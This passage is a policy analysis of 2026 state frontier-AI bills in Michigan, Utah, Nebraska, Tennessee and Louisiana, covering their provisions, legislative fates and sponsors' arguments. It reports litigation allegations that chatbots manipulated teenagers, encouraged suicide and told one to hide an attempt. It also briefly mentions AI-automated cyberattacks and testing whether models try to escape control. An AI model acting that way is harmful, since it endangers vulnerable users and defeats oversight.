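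Lightner's quoted words are therefore good evidence that she wanted to punish criminals who use AI, but they reveal little about how seriously she took mass-casualty risks. Her decision to sponsor HB 4668 is better evidence of that than anything she said at the hearing.

### The Michigan bill after September 2025

The Judiciary Committee reported HB 4668 to the full House without amendment on September 10, 2025, but the bill did not get a floor vote. According to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025), the House sent it to the Committee on Communications and Technology the next day, then moved it to the Committee on Regulatory Reform on September 18. MichiganVotes lists no later action and gives no reason for either transfer.

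The bill was referred twice in eight days and then went no further, which suggests that the House's leaders were in no hurry to pass it. The second referral was not necessarily hostile, since a bill about technology companies could reasonably go to a technology committee. The press had already called the bill bipartisan, but Lightner's is the only name on the introduced text.

Michigan's two-year session ends in December 2026, and any bill not passed by then lapses. HB 4668 would also need new dates, because its duties were supposed to start on January 1, 2026.

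### The four bills of 2026

The four later bills are much closer to California's SB 53 and to one another than to Michigan's bill. They use essentially the same thresholds as SB 53 for computing, revenue and catastrophic risk. They also copy its main duties for large developers, which are to publish a safety plan, provide risk summaries with each new model, report incidents within 15 days and regularly summarize the risks from in-house use.

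The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills combined these duties with rules for chatbots. All three cover conversational services that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users. (The Nebraska committee's summary gives the threshold as 10 million, but the bill sets it at one million.) A company must report a child safety incident if its chatbot behaves toward a minor in a way that, from a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Because the test is based on human conduct, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether software can have intent.

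The three bills differ over which chatbot companies must comply. Suppose a company with $30 million in revenue uses someone else's model, under license, to run a companion app for two million people a month. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) would require the company to publish a child-protection plan, because it applies to any provider of a covered chatbot with revenue of at least $25 million. Tennessee's original bill would have too. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), Fiefia's first substitute for his own bill, would not, because its child-safety duties apply only to large frontier developers that run chatbots themselves.

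Nebraska and Tennessee set fines of up to $50,000 per violation for chatbot providers, compared with $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation. But both fines equal 0.2% of the revenue threshold, which is $25 million for chatbot providers and $500 million for large frontier developers.

The table uses the Michigan and Nebraska bills as introduced, Utah's first substitute, and the Louisiana bill as it left committee. The Tennessee column is based on LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026), which summarizes the bill before the House amended it. StateScoop (2026) reported that the amendments narrowed the bill considerably after a White House review.

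| | Michigan HB 4668 | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB1083 | Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Louisiana SB 474 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Lightner | Fiefia | Storer | Zachary, Yager | Miller |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with computing worth $5 million on one model and $100 million in total over 12 months | Developers at 10^26 operations with revenue of $500 million | As in Utah, plus chatbot providers with revenue of $25 million | As in Nebraska | Developers above 10^26 operations, or with a costly distilled model, and revenue above $500 million |
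| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | 50 people or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion, with a focus on critical infrastructure |
| Publishing duties | Safety plan; risk report every 90 days | Safety plan; risk summaries before release | Safety plan; risk summaries by release | Safety plan; risk summaries before release | Safety plan; risk summaries by release |
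| Incident reports to the state | On the company's own terms | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Compulsory outside audit | Every year | No | No | No | Every year from July 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million; $500 for retaliation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million; $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million, then $3 million; $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million, then $10 million |
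| Child safety | None | Plan and incident reports from large developers that run chatbots | Plan and incident reports from chatbot providers | Plan and incident reports from chatbot providers | None |
| Deference to federal rules | None | State may accept equivalent federal incident reporting | Same | State must designate equivalent federal rules | State may accept equivalent federal incident reporting |

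### What the sponsors took from California and New York

Most of the frontier provisions in the 2026 bills come from SB 53, often in the same words. The sponsors kept SB 53's three main routes to catastrophe and its exception for information people could find elsewhere. Sponsors in Nebraska, Tennessee and Louisiana also copied the clause that lets a company meet its publishing duties through its system card.

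Louisiana's bill is the closest in structure to California's SB 53. Miller kept SB 53's term for a safety plan, "frontier AI framework", and its rule that only employees who work on risk get whistleblower protection. Like SB 53, his bill would also override local rules on catastrophic AI risk. LegiPlex's *Tennessee 2025-2026 Regular Session*, a bill-tracking page, lists both SB 53 and Miller's bill as similar to Tennessee's bill.

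Other clauses match New York's RAISE Act. Michigan's threshold of 100 people or $1 billion and its rule about harm that a person inflicts with a model's help both appear in the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The penalties in Utah and Tennessee, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, match those New York adopted when it softened the act. Nebraska's exemption for university research also follows New York's.

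The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 474* (2026) also adopts New York's rule on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. The rule covers any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. Without it, a company could distill a model nearly as dangerous as a frontier model and avoid the bill's requirements, because distillation can use far less than 10^26 operations.

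Some provisions are stricter than the California law they resemble. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model made by Tamarack, the imaginary company in the earlier SB 53 example, and no one was hurt. California would not require a report, but the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills would have required one within 15 days. The Louisiana bill would have required one only if the theft led to death, injury or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

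The Utah and Nebraska bills also protect more whistleblowers than California does, because they cover employees whose jobs don't involve risk assessment. If an engineer in Tamarack's sales department learned that the company was ignoring its safety plan, Utah's bill would protect her if she told the state's AI office in writing or used the company's internal reporting process. She could recover double her lost pay if the company fired her. Utah's bill would not protect her if she reported only to a federal agency, but Nebraska's would.

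### What they added

The main addition in the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills is child safety, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers.

Miller made quite different additions to his bill, the Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act, which mentions the state's refineries, chemical plants and major ports. Companies would have to set specific thresholds for a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure, and the state could pass incident reports to the federal cybersecurity agency. Companies would also have to report any case in which their model gave someone usable help, not otherwise available to that person, with a chemical or biological weapon, even if no attack followed. The bill leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the other four bills include.

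Louisiana's bill would have the toughest enforcement of the five. From July 2028 a large developer would need a yearly outside audit, and every year it would have to certify to the attorney general that it had followed its plan or explain where it had not. A second violation of the same requirement could cost $10 million, more than three times the maximum in New York or Illinois. The audit would be less public than Michigan's, because the company would publish only a high-level summary.

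The text that left committee had drafting errors that might have undermined these penalties. The penalty clause cites section 3111.2 for the audit and certification duties, but that section contains only definitions, and the duties are in section 3111.3. The definition of a frontier developer breaks off before the computing power threshold. The Senate later adopted amendments from its Legislative Bureau, which checks bills for technical mistakes, and these may have fixed some of the errors.

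Storer's main change to the frontier rules was to give the state attorney general more power. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions, but Nebraska's attorney general could have changed the thresholds by regulation every year. This would have let the state update the law for new training methods, but it would also have let one official decide which companies the law covered. The bill would also have created a fund for juvenile mental health services, but it named no source of money for it. Penalties would have gone to schools, as the state constitution requires.

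Utah's bill would put penalties into an account that pays for more enforcement, including expert witnesses and technical advisors. This would help a small state enforce the law against a large company, but it would also give the attorney general's office a financial reason to bring cases.

### How far the bills defer to Washington

All four bills from 2026 allow for federal rules, which a Republican sponsor could cite when the White House objected to state regulation. SB 53 has a similar clause, so the idea is not unique to Republican bills. Under Nebraska's bill, the attorney general could designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A company that chose to follow it would no longer have to meet the state's own incident reporting standards.

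In all four states, this deference applies only to incident reporting. If Congress passed a law on safety plans and left state laws in place, companies would still have to meet each state's own plan requirement.

The clause can even increase a state's power. In Nebraska, Tennessee and Louisiana, a company that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law. Federal guidance is often voluntary, so a state attorney general could impose fines for failing to follow guidance that no federal agency could enforce.

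Because so much of the text is borrowed, it is weak evidence of what any one sponsor thinks about catastrophic risk. The Tennessee bill shares its short title, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, with an Illinois bill, which suggests a common template. But the borrowing does show that the sponsors were willing to use ideas from SB 53 even though Democrats had passed it. The changes to the borrowed text are better evidence of individual sponsors' views, and many of them made the bills tougher.

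### Nebraska's committee replaces the text

Storer introduced LB1083 with Senator Carolyn Bosn on January 15, 2026. At the February 9 hearing, Storer argued that the bill complied with Trump's executive order because the order lets states regulate AI where minors are concerned, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. That argument works better for the chatbot provisions than for the frontier provisions, which have no particular connection to children.

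Seven people besides Storer testified for the bill, including a representative of the attorney general's office, and no one testified against it. On February 19 Storer made it her priority bill, one of the clearest signs of commitment from any sponsor in the five states. Each senator can choose only one priority bill a year, and the designation improves the bill's chance of being debated.

The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee then approved the bill 7 to 0, with one member absent, and recommended an amendment. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), the amendment, AM2618, would have replaced the bill's entire text with that of LB939, a chatbot bill by Senator Dave Murman. LB1083 would have lost its frontier duties and would no longer have been a frontier safety bill.

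Murman's text, which the committee chose, is no more lenient than Storer's bill. It would require companies with humanlike chatbots to put users' well-being ahead of profit and would bar minors from humanlike features. Users could also sue for $100 to $10,000 per incident, or for their actual losses if greater. A class action by 1,000 users over one incident each could cost a company up to $10 million in statutory damages. Storer's bill allowed only the attorney general to enforce its chatbot rules, with a maximum of $50,000 per violation. The Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance had testified for both bills, so the committee probably did not lose their support by making the change.

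The statement gives no reason for the substitution. The committee may have thought that only the chatbot provisions were safe from federal challenge, or it may have wanted to use Storer's priority designation to get Murman's text to the floor. The unanimous vote to advance LB1083 was not a vote for frontier AI rules.

The amended bill reached the first stage of floor debate on March 24 but went no further. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows that the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17. This was probably a routine end-of-session step, since LegiPlex's *Nebraska 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026) lists an unrelated bill on court declarations as failing the same day. The full legislature never voted on Storer's text or on Murman's replacement.

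Storer and eight other senators then proposed an interim study. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026) would have the same committee examine state and federal AI legislation and recommend what Nebraska should do. It describes the safety plans and incident reports in Storer's original bill but does not mention the text that replaced them. Two of the sponsors, Senators Hardin and von Gillern, had voted in committee to replace her bill, so they apparently still thought the subject was worth pursuing.

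### Louisiana's bill stops short of a Senate vote

Miller introduced SB 474 on March 31, 2026, when many of his colleagues were already withdrawing their AI bills. Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) reported that legislators had dropped at least a third of nearly 20 AI bills. They feared losing federal broadband money, which Trump had threatened in an executive order to withhold from states with AI laws his administration opposed. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican who shelved two bills, said of the money, "I'm not going to jeopardize that." Some legislators said that Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to withdraw their bills.

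SB 474 nevertheless advanced quickly at first. On April 15 the Senate's commerce committee reported it favorably on a motion by Edward Price, a Democrat. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB474 by Gregory Miller* (2026) records "Without Objection", meaning that no member openly opposed the bill, but does not show how many actively supported it.

Six days later the full Senate took up the bill, adopted the floor amendments, and returned it to the calendar "subject to call" so that Miller could bring it back later, but he did not. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB474* (2026) still listed the bill that way in August, after the session had ended.

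The official history gives no reason for the halt. The most likely explanation is pressure from Washington and the governor's office, given what was happening to other AI bills. By the time of the Illuminator's report, the only AI bills to reach a floor vote were three about sexual content and children, an area that a White House policy paper had left to the states. "We're passing child safety bills," said Cameron Henry, the Senate's Republican president. Miller's SB 474 was especially exposed to the pressure because it was about ports, refineries and weapons. Still, it may have stalled for a simpler reason, such as a lack of votes or time.

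Storer's and Miller's bills both stopped advancing without a recorded floor vote against them. Utah's legislature ended its session on March 6 without passing HB 286. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that the Tennessee House passed a narrowed bill in April, sponsored by 15 Republicans and one Democrat, but the State of Tennessee (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

### Plans for 2027

Fiefia has come closest to announcing another attempt. A few days after Utah's session ended, he told Bloomberg Government (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026) that he expected the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. He didn't say what would make it stronger, but his first substitute has no compulsory audit and applies its child-safety rules only to the largest developers. He could strengthen it considerably by copying clauses from the Louisiana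 and Nebraska bills.

In Nebraska, the interim study could produce a new bill for the session that starts in January 2027, though the committee in charge of it removed the frontier duties from LB1083. Reintroducing SB 474 soon would be harder in Louisiana, where the legislature concentrates on budget and tax matters in odd-numbered years. Each member may file only five bills on other subjects in those years, so Miller would have to choose SB 474 over most of his other priorities.

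## The argument from harm to children and to public safety

Storer, Fiefia and Zachary argued that AI chatbots had already hurt children and that the technology behind them could also cause a disaster. Bills in at least four states (Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah) joined the two concerns in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. The fullest version of the argument is Storer's opening statement on LB1083, which appears in the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026), the transcript of the February 9 hearing. It has four steps:

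1. Chatbots have already seriously harmed minors.
2. The frontier models that could cause a catastrophe also power the chatbots that children use.
3. The public does not fully understand these models, and in many cases neither do the companies that built them.
4. One law should therefore make companies disclose how they manage both kinds of risk.

"These are not separate problems," Storer told the committee. She also compared AI with social media, whose dangers to children she had raised with the same committee a year earlier. Her witnesses expanded on the comparison. Michele Neily, a retired FBI agent who leads the Nebraska chapter of Mothers Against Media Addiction, said that she had helped imprison people who sold fentanyl through social media but "could do nothing about the platforms". Suzie Fogarty, a former teacher, said that social media companies had buried research showing harm to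 children.

That history is a good reason not to rely on chatbot companies to regulate themselves, but a weaker reason for rules about weapons and cyberattacks, because social media's effects on teenagers are poor evidence of whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen.

### The deaths of two teenagers

Storer began by saying that a teenager in Florida took his own life in 2024 after long, manipulative conversations with a chatbot. She said a 16-year-old in California did the same in 2025 after ChatGPT encouraged him, gave him detailed guidance and told him to hide an earlier attempt from his parents. She also cited reports of chatbots making users delusional and of AI systems producing sexualized content about children, and called all of these "documented incidents".

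Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* describes Fiefia telling the story of the California teenager, Adam Raine, on the floor of the Utah House. Fiefia said that what happened "was preventable" and that the company had released the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols.

Storer and Fiefia both stated the families' court allegations as fact. The Upper Cumberland Business Journal, drawing on a press release for the Tennessee bill, was more careful. It reported that the Raine family "alleges" that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself, and that Megan Garcia, the mother in the Florida case, alleged that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son to detach from reality. Zachary went further in his own statement, saying that chatbots "have contributed to the harm and death of children".

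A complaint states what a plaintiff hopes to prove, and none of the three sponsors cited a verdict or an official investigation. Chat logs could show what a chatbot wrote, but a court would still have to decide whether the messages caused a death and whether the company was at fault. Storer was right that these cases were not hypothetical, but "documented" was too strong a word for the chatbots' role in the deaths.

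The claim about a rushed release also comes from the litigation. Neily told the Nebraska committee that a court filing "suggests" the company had rushed the model to market in violation of its own safety procedures. Fiefia made the claim without that qualification in the remarks Utah Public Radio quoted. This part of the story best suited his bill, HB 286, which would have required a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. A company could have faced a penalty for skipping promised tests to release a model early, but not for promising only a few days of testing.

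A legislature needs only a good reason to worry before it asks companies for a published plan, so the sponsors needed less proof than a court would need to find a company liable and order it to pay damages. Detailed allegations about two deaths are a good reason, but they don't show how often chatbots cause such harm.

The speakers mostly addressed that question with figures on use. Zachary told the House Commerce Committee that two in three teenagers use AI and 30% use it daily, according to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026). The article is an AI-written summary, and its date of March 19 conflicts with LegiScan, which dates the committee's 20 to 0 vote to March 25. In Nebraska, Nate Grasz of the Nebraska Family Alliance said that 72% of American teenagers had used a companion chatbot but that only 37%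 of parents knew their own child had used an AI chatbot.

Such figures show only how many children could come to harm. Ken Zoucha, a pediatrician who supported LB1083, said he had not heard of any such tragedy in Nebraska, but he expected the problem to reach the Midwest from the coasts, as he said fentanyl and the harms of social media had.

Storer's written case was more guarded than her speech. In *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083*, Storer (2026) referred to "potential risks" to children and the public and acknowledged that AI companies were already working on protections. That is still enough to justify a bill to have companies describe those protections.

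### Cyberattacks and weapons

Storer spent less time on public safety. She said it had emerged in November 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was automating attacks on US computer systems with the help of American AI. She did not name the AI company, the targets or her source. The Tennessee release claimed more broadly that adversaries in North Korea and China had used AI to attack American businesses and hospitals.

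Neither account describes a catastrophe as the bills define it. If hackers used a model to help them break into one hospital, the attack would probably not cause enough casualties or damage to meet the threshold, and the model would be acting under human oversight.

The attacks support the argument better as evidence of what models can do. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who had also testified for Lightner's bill in Michigan, told the Nebraska committee that attackers were automating major cyberattacks with little or no human involvement. If he was right, developers have good reason to assess whether a later model could do the same on a much larger scale, and LB1083 would have required that assessment.

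The claims about weapons varied in strength. Storer said there were reports of AI systems producing step-by-step guidance for dangerous weapons. Doris said AI could already give someone with minimal technical background instructions for a bioweapon. The Tennessee release said AI companies had acknowledged only that their most advanced systems "could soon help" people create biological weapons.

The Tennessee claim is the easiest to defend, because making a weapon takes more than instructions. A person would still have to get the materials and do laboratory work that written steps might not make much easier. This weaker claim is also enough for the sponsors' purpose, since a safety plan is a precaution against something that has not happened yet.

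Storer also cited as evidence the worries of people inside the AI industry, saying, "When the people building something tell us they're worried about it, we should listen." She named no one, but such warnings exist, including the employees' statement in California's committee analysis of SB 1047. Employees who criticize their own industry are more believable because they often have something to lose. Their warnings show that well-informed people take the risk seriously, though those people could still be wrong about how likely a disaster is.

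### Public safety without children in Louisiana

Miller's bill reflects the public-safety argument alone. The Louisiana Legislature's *Digest SB 474 Engrossed* (2026) lists no duties toward children. A company reporting an incident would have to state whether the incident posed risks to energy, health care or port infrastructure. It would have to report an active cyberattack on critical infrastructure within 24 hours. The state would review the bill's definitions each year, consulting the governor's homeland security office and considering the views of infrastructure operators and new developments in biochemical weapons.

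The focus on infrastructure gives state legislators a local reason to care about frontier models. A successful attack on a refinery or port in Louisiana would hurt people there, and state agencies would have to respond. Storer did not name a comparable target in Nebraska in her opening statement.

Lightner's bill in Michigan also had no child-safety duties. So Republicans in two of the five states proposed frontier rules without the appeal of protecting children, though neither bill got a floor vote.

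### Whether shared models justify a shared bill

Storer's claim that the same models power children's chatbots is true of some of the largest services, whose owners build frontier models themselves. It is less true of companion apps, which may run on models below the bills' computing threshold.

LB1083 did not depend on the claim, because its child-safety rules applied to any provider of a covered chatbot with enough revenue, whatever model it used. That scope made sense, since a small model can also encourage a vulnerable teenager to hurt himself, but it meant that the two halves of the bill covered partly different companies.

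The same precautions won't necessarily address both risks, even when one model creates them. A frontier developer following an excellent plan against catastrophic risk might test whether its model can help make a pathogen, protect the weights from theft and check whether the model tries to escape control. Those steps wouldn't show how the model responds to a lonely 15-year-old after three weeks of nightly conversations.

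Many such cases together would not count as a catastrophe under the bill either. If the model encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations, these would probably count as 60 incidents with one victim each. A plan against mass casualties would therefore do little to protect a child using a chatbot, which is why the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills needed separate child-protection plans.

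The two halves did overlap. The attorney general would enforce both, and in Nebraska the same whistleblower rules would protect an employee who reported either kind of danger. If a company cut its testing short to beat a competitor, as Fiefia said had happened with Raine's chatbot, it might skip tests for weapons as well as tests for conversations about suicide, and the same engineer could notice both omissions.

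Parents who had lost children to online harms made a related argument for HB 286. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) quotes a letter from their group, ParentsRISE!, about what happens when a powerful industry "moves fast and dismisses concern" because it expects no one to hold it responsible. On this view, the dangers to children and to public safety belong in one bill because the same pressures lead companies to neglect both. That is a better argument for combining them than Storer's point about shared models.

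It still makes combining chatbot rules with catastrophic-risk rules convenient rather than necessary. California's law protecting employees who report catastrophic risks has no chatbot rules, and a chatbot law could include its own whistleblower protection.

Storer's remark that companies don't fully understand their own systems applies equally to child safety and public safety. A developer that cannot predict how its model will talk to a child may not be able to predict how it will respond to a terrorist. But this lack of understanding also limits what her bill could achieve, because companies can disclose only what they know.

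### What Nebraska's witnesses cared about

After Storer, seven people testified for LB1083, and six of them spoke wholly or mainly about children. Only Doris discussed hacking, bioweapons and loss of control at any length. Marion Miner of the Nebraska Catholic Conference called both parts of the bill important but said the conference supported it "primarily for the child protection component". Bebe Strnad, who leads the attorney general's consumer protection bureau, also focused on harm to children.

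The senators showed no more interest in catastrophic risk, and none of them asked about weapons or cyberattacks. They asked about costs, the attorney general's power to change definitions, other states' laws and whose concerns Storer's proposed amendment would address. Banks and other businesses had worried that the chatbot rules would cover ordinary help-desk software, so the amendment excluded chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or internal research.

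In her closing remarks, Storer returned to children who form relationships with chatbots and did not mention catastrophe again. When Senator Dungan asked what the bill's new fund should pay for, she said that "a lot of this is geared around mental health", especially for young people.

Fiefia and Storer most likely thought catastrophic risk was worth addressing in its own right and found children an easier subject to discuss. Fiefia also sponsored HB 438, a bill about companion chatbots only. If protecting children had been his sole aim, he could have worked on that bill and avoided a fight with the White House over HB 286. Storer likewise could have backed one of the other chatbot bills before the Nebraska committee, but she made LB1083 her priority while it still contained the frontier duties.

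### The chatbot bills of the same sessions

Of the three states that considered combined bills by Republicans, only Nebraska clearly enacted broad safety rules for chatbots in the 2026 sessions. These results show what legislators were willing to pass, but they are only indirect evidence of why the sponsors wrote their bills.

| State | Bill | Subject | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | LB1083 | Frontier models and chatbots | Committee recommended replacing the text; bill died |
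| Nebraska | LB1185 | Chatbot safety, especially for minors | Enacted as part of LB525 |
| Utah | HB 286 | Frontier models and chatbots | No final House vote |
| Utah | HB 438 | Companion chatbots | Passed the House 68–1; failed in the Senate 12–15 |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Frontier models and chatbots | Narrowed version passed the House 94–0; did not become law |
| Tennessee | SB 1580 | Claims that AI is a mental health professional | Enacted |
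| Tennessee | HB 1946 / SB 1700 | Chatbot regulation, as introduced | Enacted as a study |
| Tennessee | SB 1493 | Training AI to encourage suicide, as introduced | Enacted as a study |
| Tennessee | HB 1951 / SB 1815 | Coercive suicide, including by AI as introduced | Enacted; final treatment of AI unclear |

Nebraska's chatbot rules came from LB1185, a bill by Democratic Senator Eliot Bostar. They require a service to disclose that it is AI when a user could reasonably think otherwise. Services must also have a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide, and they may not claim to provide professional mental health care. As introduced, the bill also barred reward systems designed to keep minors on a service longer.

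LB525, which included these rules, passed 49 to 0, according to Unicameral Update, the legislature's news service. The governor approved it on April 14, three days before LB1083 formally died. But the committee's chairman had introduced the bill at the governor's request, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) also created an Agricultural Data Privacy Act, so a senator who cared only about farm data had reason to vote yes. The committee's earlier 8 to 0 vote on LB1185 alone, recorded in the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026), is better evidence of support for chatbot rules, though only eight senators voted.

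Utah did not enact a chatbot safety law in 2026. The House easily passed a chatbot bill, HB 438, on February 20, but the Senate, which had a large Republican majority, voted it down on March 5, according to the Better Utah Institute. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* attributes the failure of HB 286 and HB 438 to concerns about some of their provisions. Governor Spencer Cox counted the loss of HB 438 among his frustrations with the session and hoped the bill would return. Utah enacted four other AI bills that year, on the origin of digital content, AI-altered identities, health insurance and the state's AI office, according to the legal website Ungovr.

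The failure of HB 438, Fiefia's chatbot bill, shows that protecting children was not enough to get an AI bill through a Republican legislature. Even so, Utah House leaders treated it differently from Fiefia's other bill, HB 286. Speaker Mike Schultz, the leader whose help Fiefia needed most, said the House would "for sure" move ahead with the chatbot bill. The public-safety argument was a liability with Schultz. He said he understood the federal government's concerns about HB 286 because it put national security matters into state law.

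Tennessee's one clear new chatbot rule is narrow. SB 1580, signed on April 1, bars companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional and lets people sue over violations, according to LexBlog. A company whose chatbot isn't presented that way could still let it give a teenager dangerous advice without breaking that law.

Tennessee legislators turned two broader bills into studies. One, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, had Democratic sponsors. The study that replaced it must look at safeguards for minors, free speech, costs and other states' rules, according to BillTrack50's *TN HB1946*. The other bill would have made it a serious felony to train AI to encourage suicide or to develop an emotional relationship with someone, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1493*. The final law only requires a report by January 31, 2027, according to FastDemocracy.

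Tennessee also created a crime of coercive suicide. FastDemocracy's *SB 1815* shows that the bill, as introduced, applied to anyone who owned an AI system that encouraged a person to commit suicide. The State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026) lists the new crime without mentioning AI, so it does not show whether the AI clause stayed in the final law.

Zachary's combined bill ultimately failed, but no one voted against it on the Tennessee House floor, where it arrived already narrowed by amendments. The Senate had sent its own version back to committee on April 15, the day before the House vote. Legislators also avoided most of the proposed rules for chatbots, so Tennessee's results don't show that they accepted child safety measures and rejected those on catastrophic risk.

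### Industry support for the Nebraska law

The clearest contrast is in Nebraska, where a chatbot bill (LB1185) passed and a combined bill (LB1083) failed, but the two also differed in business support. Google, the technology association Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber all testified for LB1185 but not for LB1083. Bostar said the idea for LB1185 began with his own concern about children and that he then worked with industry on the text.

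Among the business witnesses, Tech Nebraska and the Omaha chamber praised LB1185 for leaving enforcement to the attorney general, not letting users sue, and not making companies that develop AI models automatically liable for how others used them. Google wanted a consistent minimum standard across the industry and said that it already directed users in crisis to suicide hotlines. It would therefore lose little if its competitors had to do so too.

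LB1083 also left enforcement to the attorney general, so fear of private lawsuits cannot explain why these groups stayed away from it. A more likely reason is that LB1083 put new duties on model developers, while LB1185 protected them from some claims. That difference would have mattered particularly to Google.

The committee wanted to replace LB1083 with Senator Murman's chatbot text, which had no frontier duties but let users sue chatbot companies. That text died too, which helps separate the effect of child safety from that of industry support. Removing the catastrophic-risk provisions was not enough to get a chatbot bill passed, and LB1185's friendlier terms for business probably helped it succeed. Senators may also have seen no need for a second chatbot law once LB525 was on its way to the governor.

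## The argument for disclosure over technical rules

Storer and Fiefia expected opponents to accuse them of government overreach, and both answered the charge while presenting their bills. Storer told the Nebraska committee that LB1083 "does not tell AI companies what to build or how they can build it". She said it banned no technology and set no technical requirements, according to the Nebraska Legislature's transcript. The largest companies would only have to write down and publish their safety plans and report incidents. She argued that a responsible company would find this easy because "all we're asking is that they tell the public what they're already doing".

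Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project argued that legislators should let companies write their own standards and "hold them to their own promises". The risks were urgent, he said, but safety testing was a young science and many of the people who understood it worked for the developers. Mike Jacobson, the committee's chair, thanked him for tactfully saying that "the government's not smart enough to really figure this out on their own", and said he tended to agree.

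This version of limited government is based on the limits of officials' knowledge. A legislature that doesn't understand a technology will probably write bad technical rules for it, but officials need less expertise to check whether a company did what it promised.

Fiefia made the same case in Utah. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) quotes him telling a House committee that HB 286 had "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms". He said he had removed a mandatory outside audit and state standards for safety protocols from the bill. *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a press release for the bill published by Utah Policy, states that it would create no new agency and that most AI companies had already volunteered to write such plans. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note*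 (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the state $105,000 a year, plus $54,800 at the start.

Lightner and Zachary also sponsored bills that let companies write their own plans. The two sponsors' reported remarks are about crime, children and public safety, so the text of their bills is the main evidence that they accepted this reasoning.

Both Storer and Fiefia aimed their bills at large companies. Storer stressed that hers would not affect Nebraska start-ups. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes HB 286 as one of two tracks in Utah's approach. The other is the state's Learning Lab, where small companies can test risky AI products under supervision without immediately facing fines.

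Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended HB 286 on conservative grounds in a 2026 Washington Examiner article, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*. He argued that limited government doesn't mean "no rules for the biggest players", which already benefit from limited liability and other legal protections. He also warned that, without American rules, multinational companies would follow those of the European Union and China. HB 286 would have done little about that because it set no standard of its own, and a company could have complied by publishing a plan built entirely on European rules.

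### A company that skips a promised test

Suppose Nebraska had enacted LB1083 as Storer introduced it, effective January 1, 2027. Tamarack, the imaginary developer with $800 million in revenue, publishes a plan in which it promises that outside biologists will spend six weeks testing whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. In March a competitor launches a better model, so Tamarack skips the test and releases its own at once.

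The Nebraska Legislature's text of the bill requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan. Tamarack has broken the law even if its model turns out to be harmless. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is.

If Tamarack's risk summary for the new model falsely claims that the biologists tested it, the company commits a second violation. The bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but this claim would not qualify if Tamarack knew it was false. Two maximum penalties would total $2 million, or 0.25% of Tamarack's revenue.

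The attorney general would first have to find out, and LB1083 requires no audit and gives the state no power of its own to inspect Tamarack's testing records. Someone might notice that the published summary doesn't mention the biologists, or an employee might report the company. If Tamarack punished her for reporting it, she could sue.

| What Tamarack does | Can the state penalize it under LB1083? |
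|---|---|
| Skips a test that its plan promised | Yes, even if nobody is hurt |
| Knowingly claims that the test took place | Yes |
| Never promises the test | No, if the plan covers the required topics |
| Drops the test from its plan, then publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days | Probably not |
| Runs the test, gets an alarming result and releases the model anyway | Only if the plan ruled that out |
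| Follows its plan, but the model contributes to a disaster | No, if it reports the incident; other laws may apply |

The 30 days allowed for publishing changes could be a serious loophole. Tamarack might drop the test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change the following month. The attorney general could argue that the published plan still bound the company on Tuesday, but the bill is unclear on this. It also sets no standard for a good justification, so "our competitor released first" might be enough. Utah's HB 286 has the same 30-day rule.

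### Whether the state stays out of development

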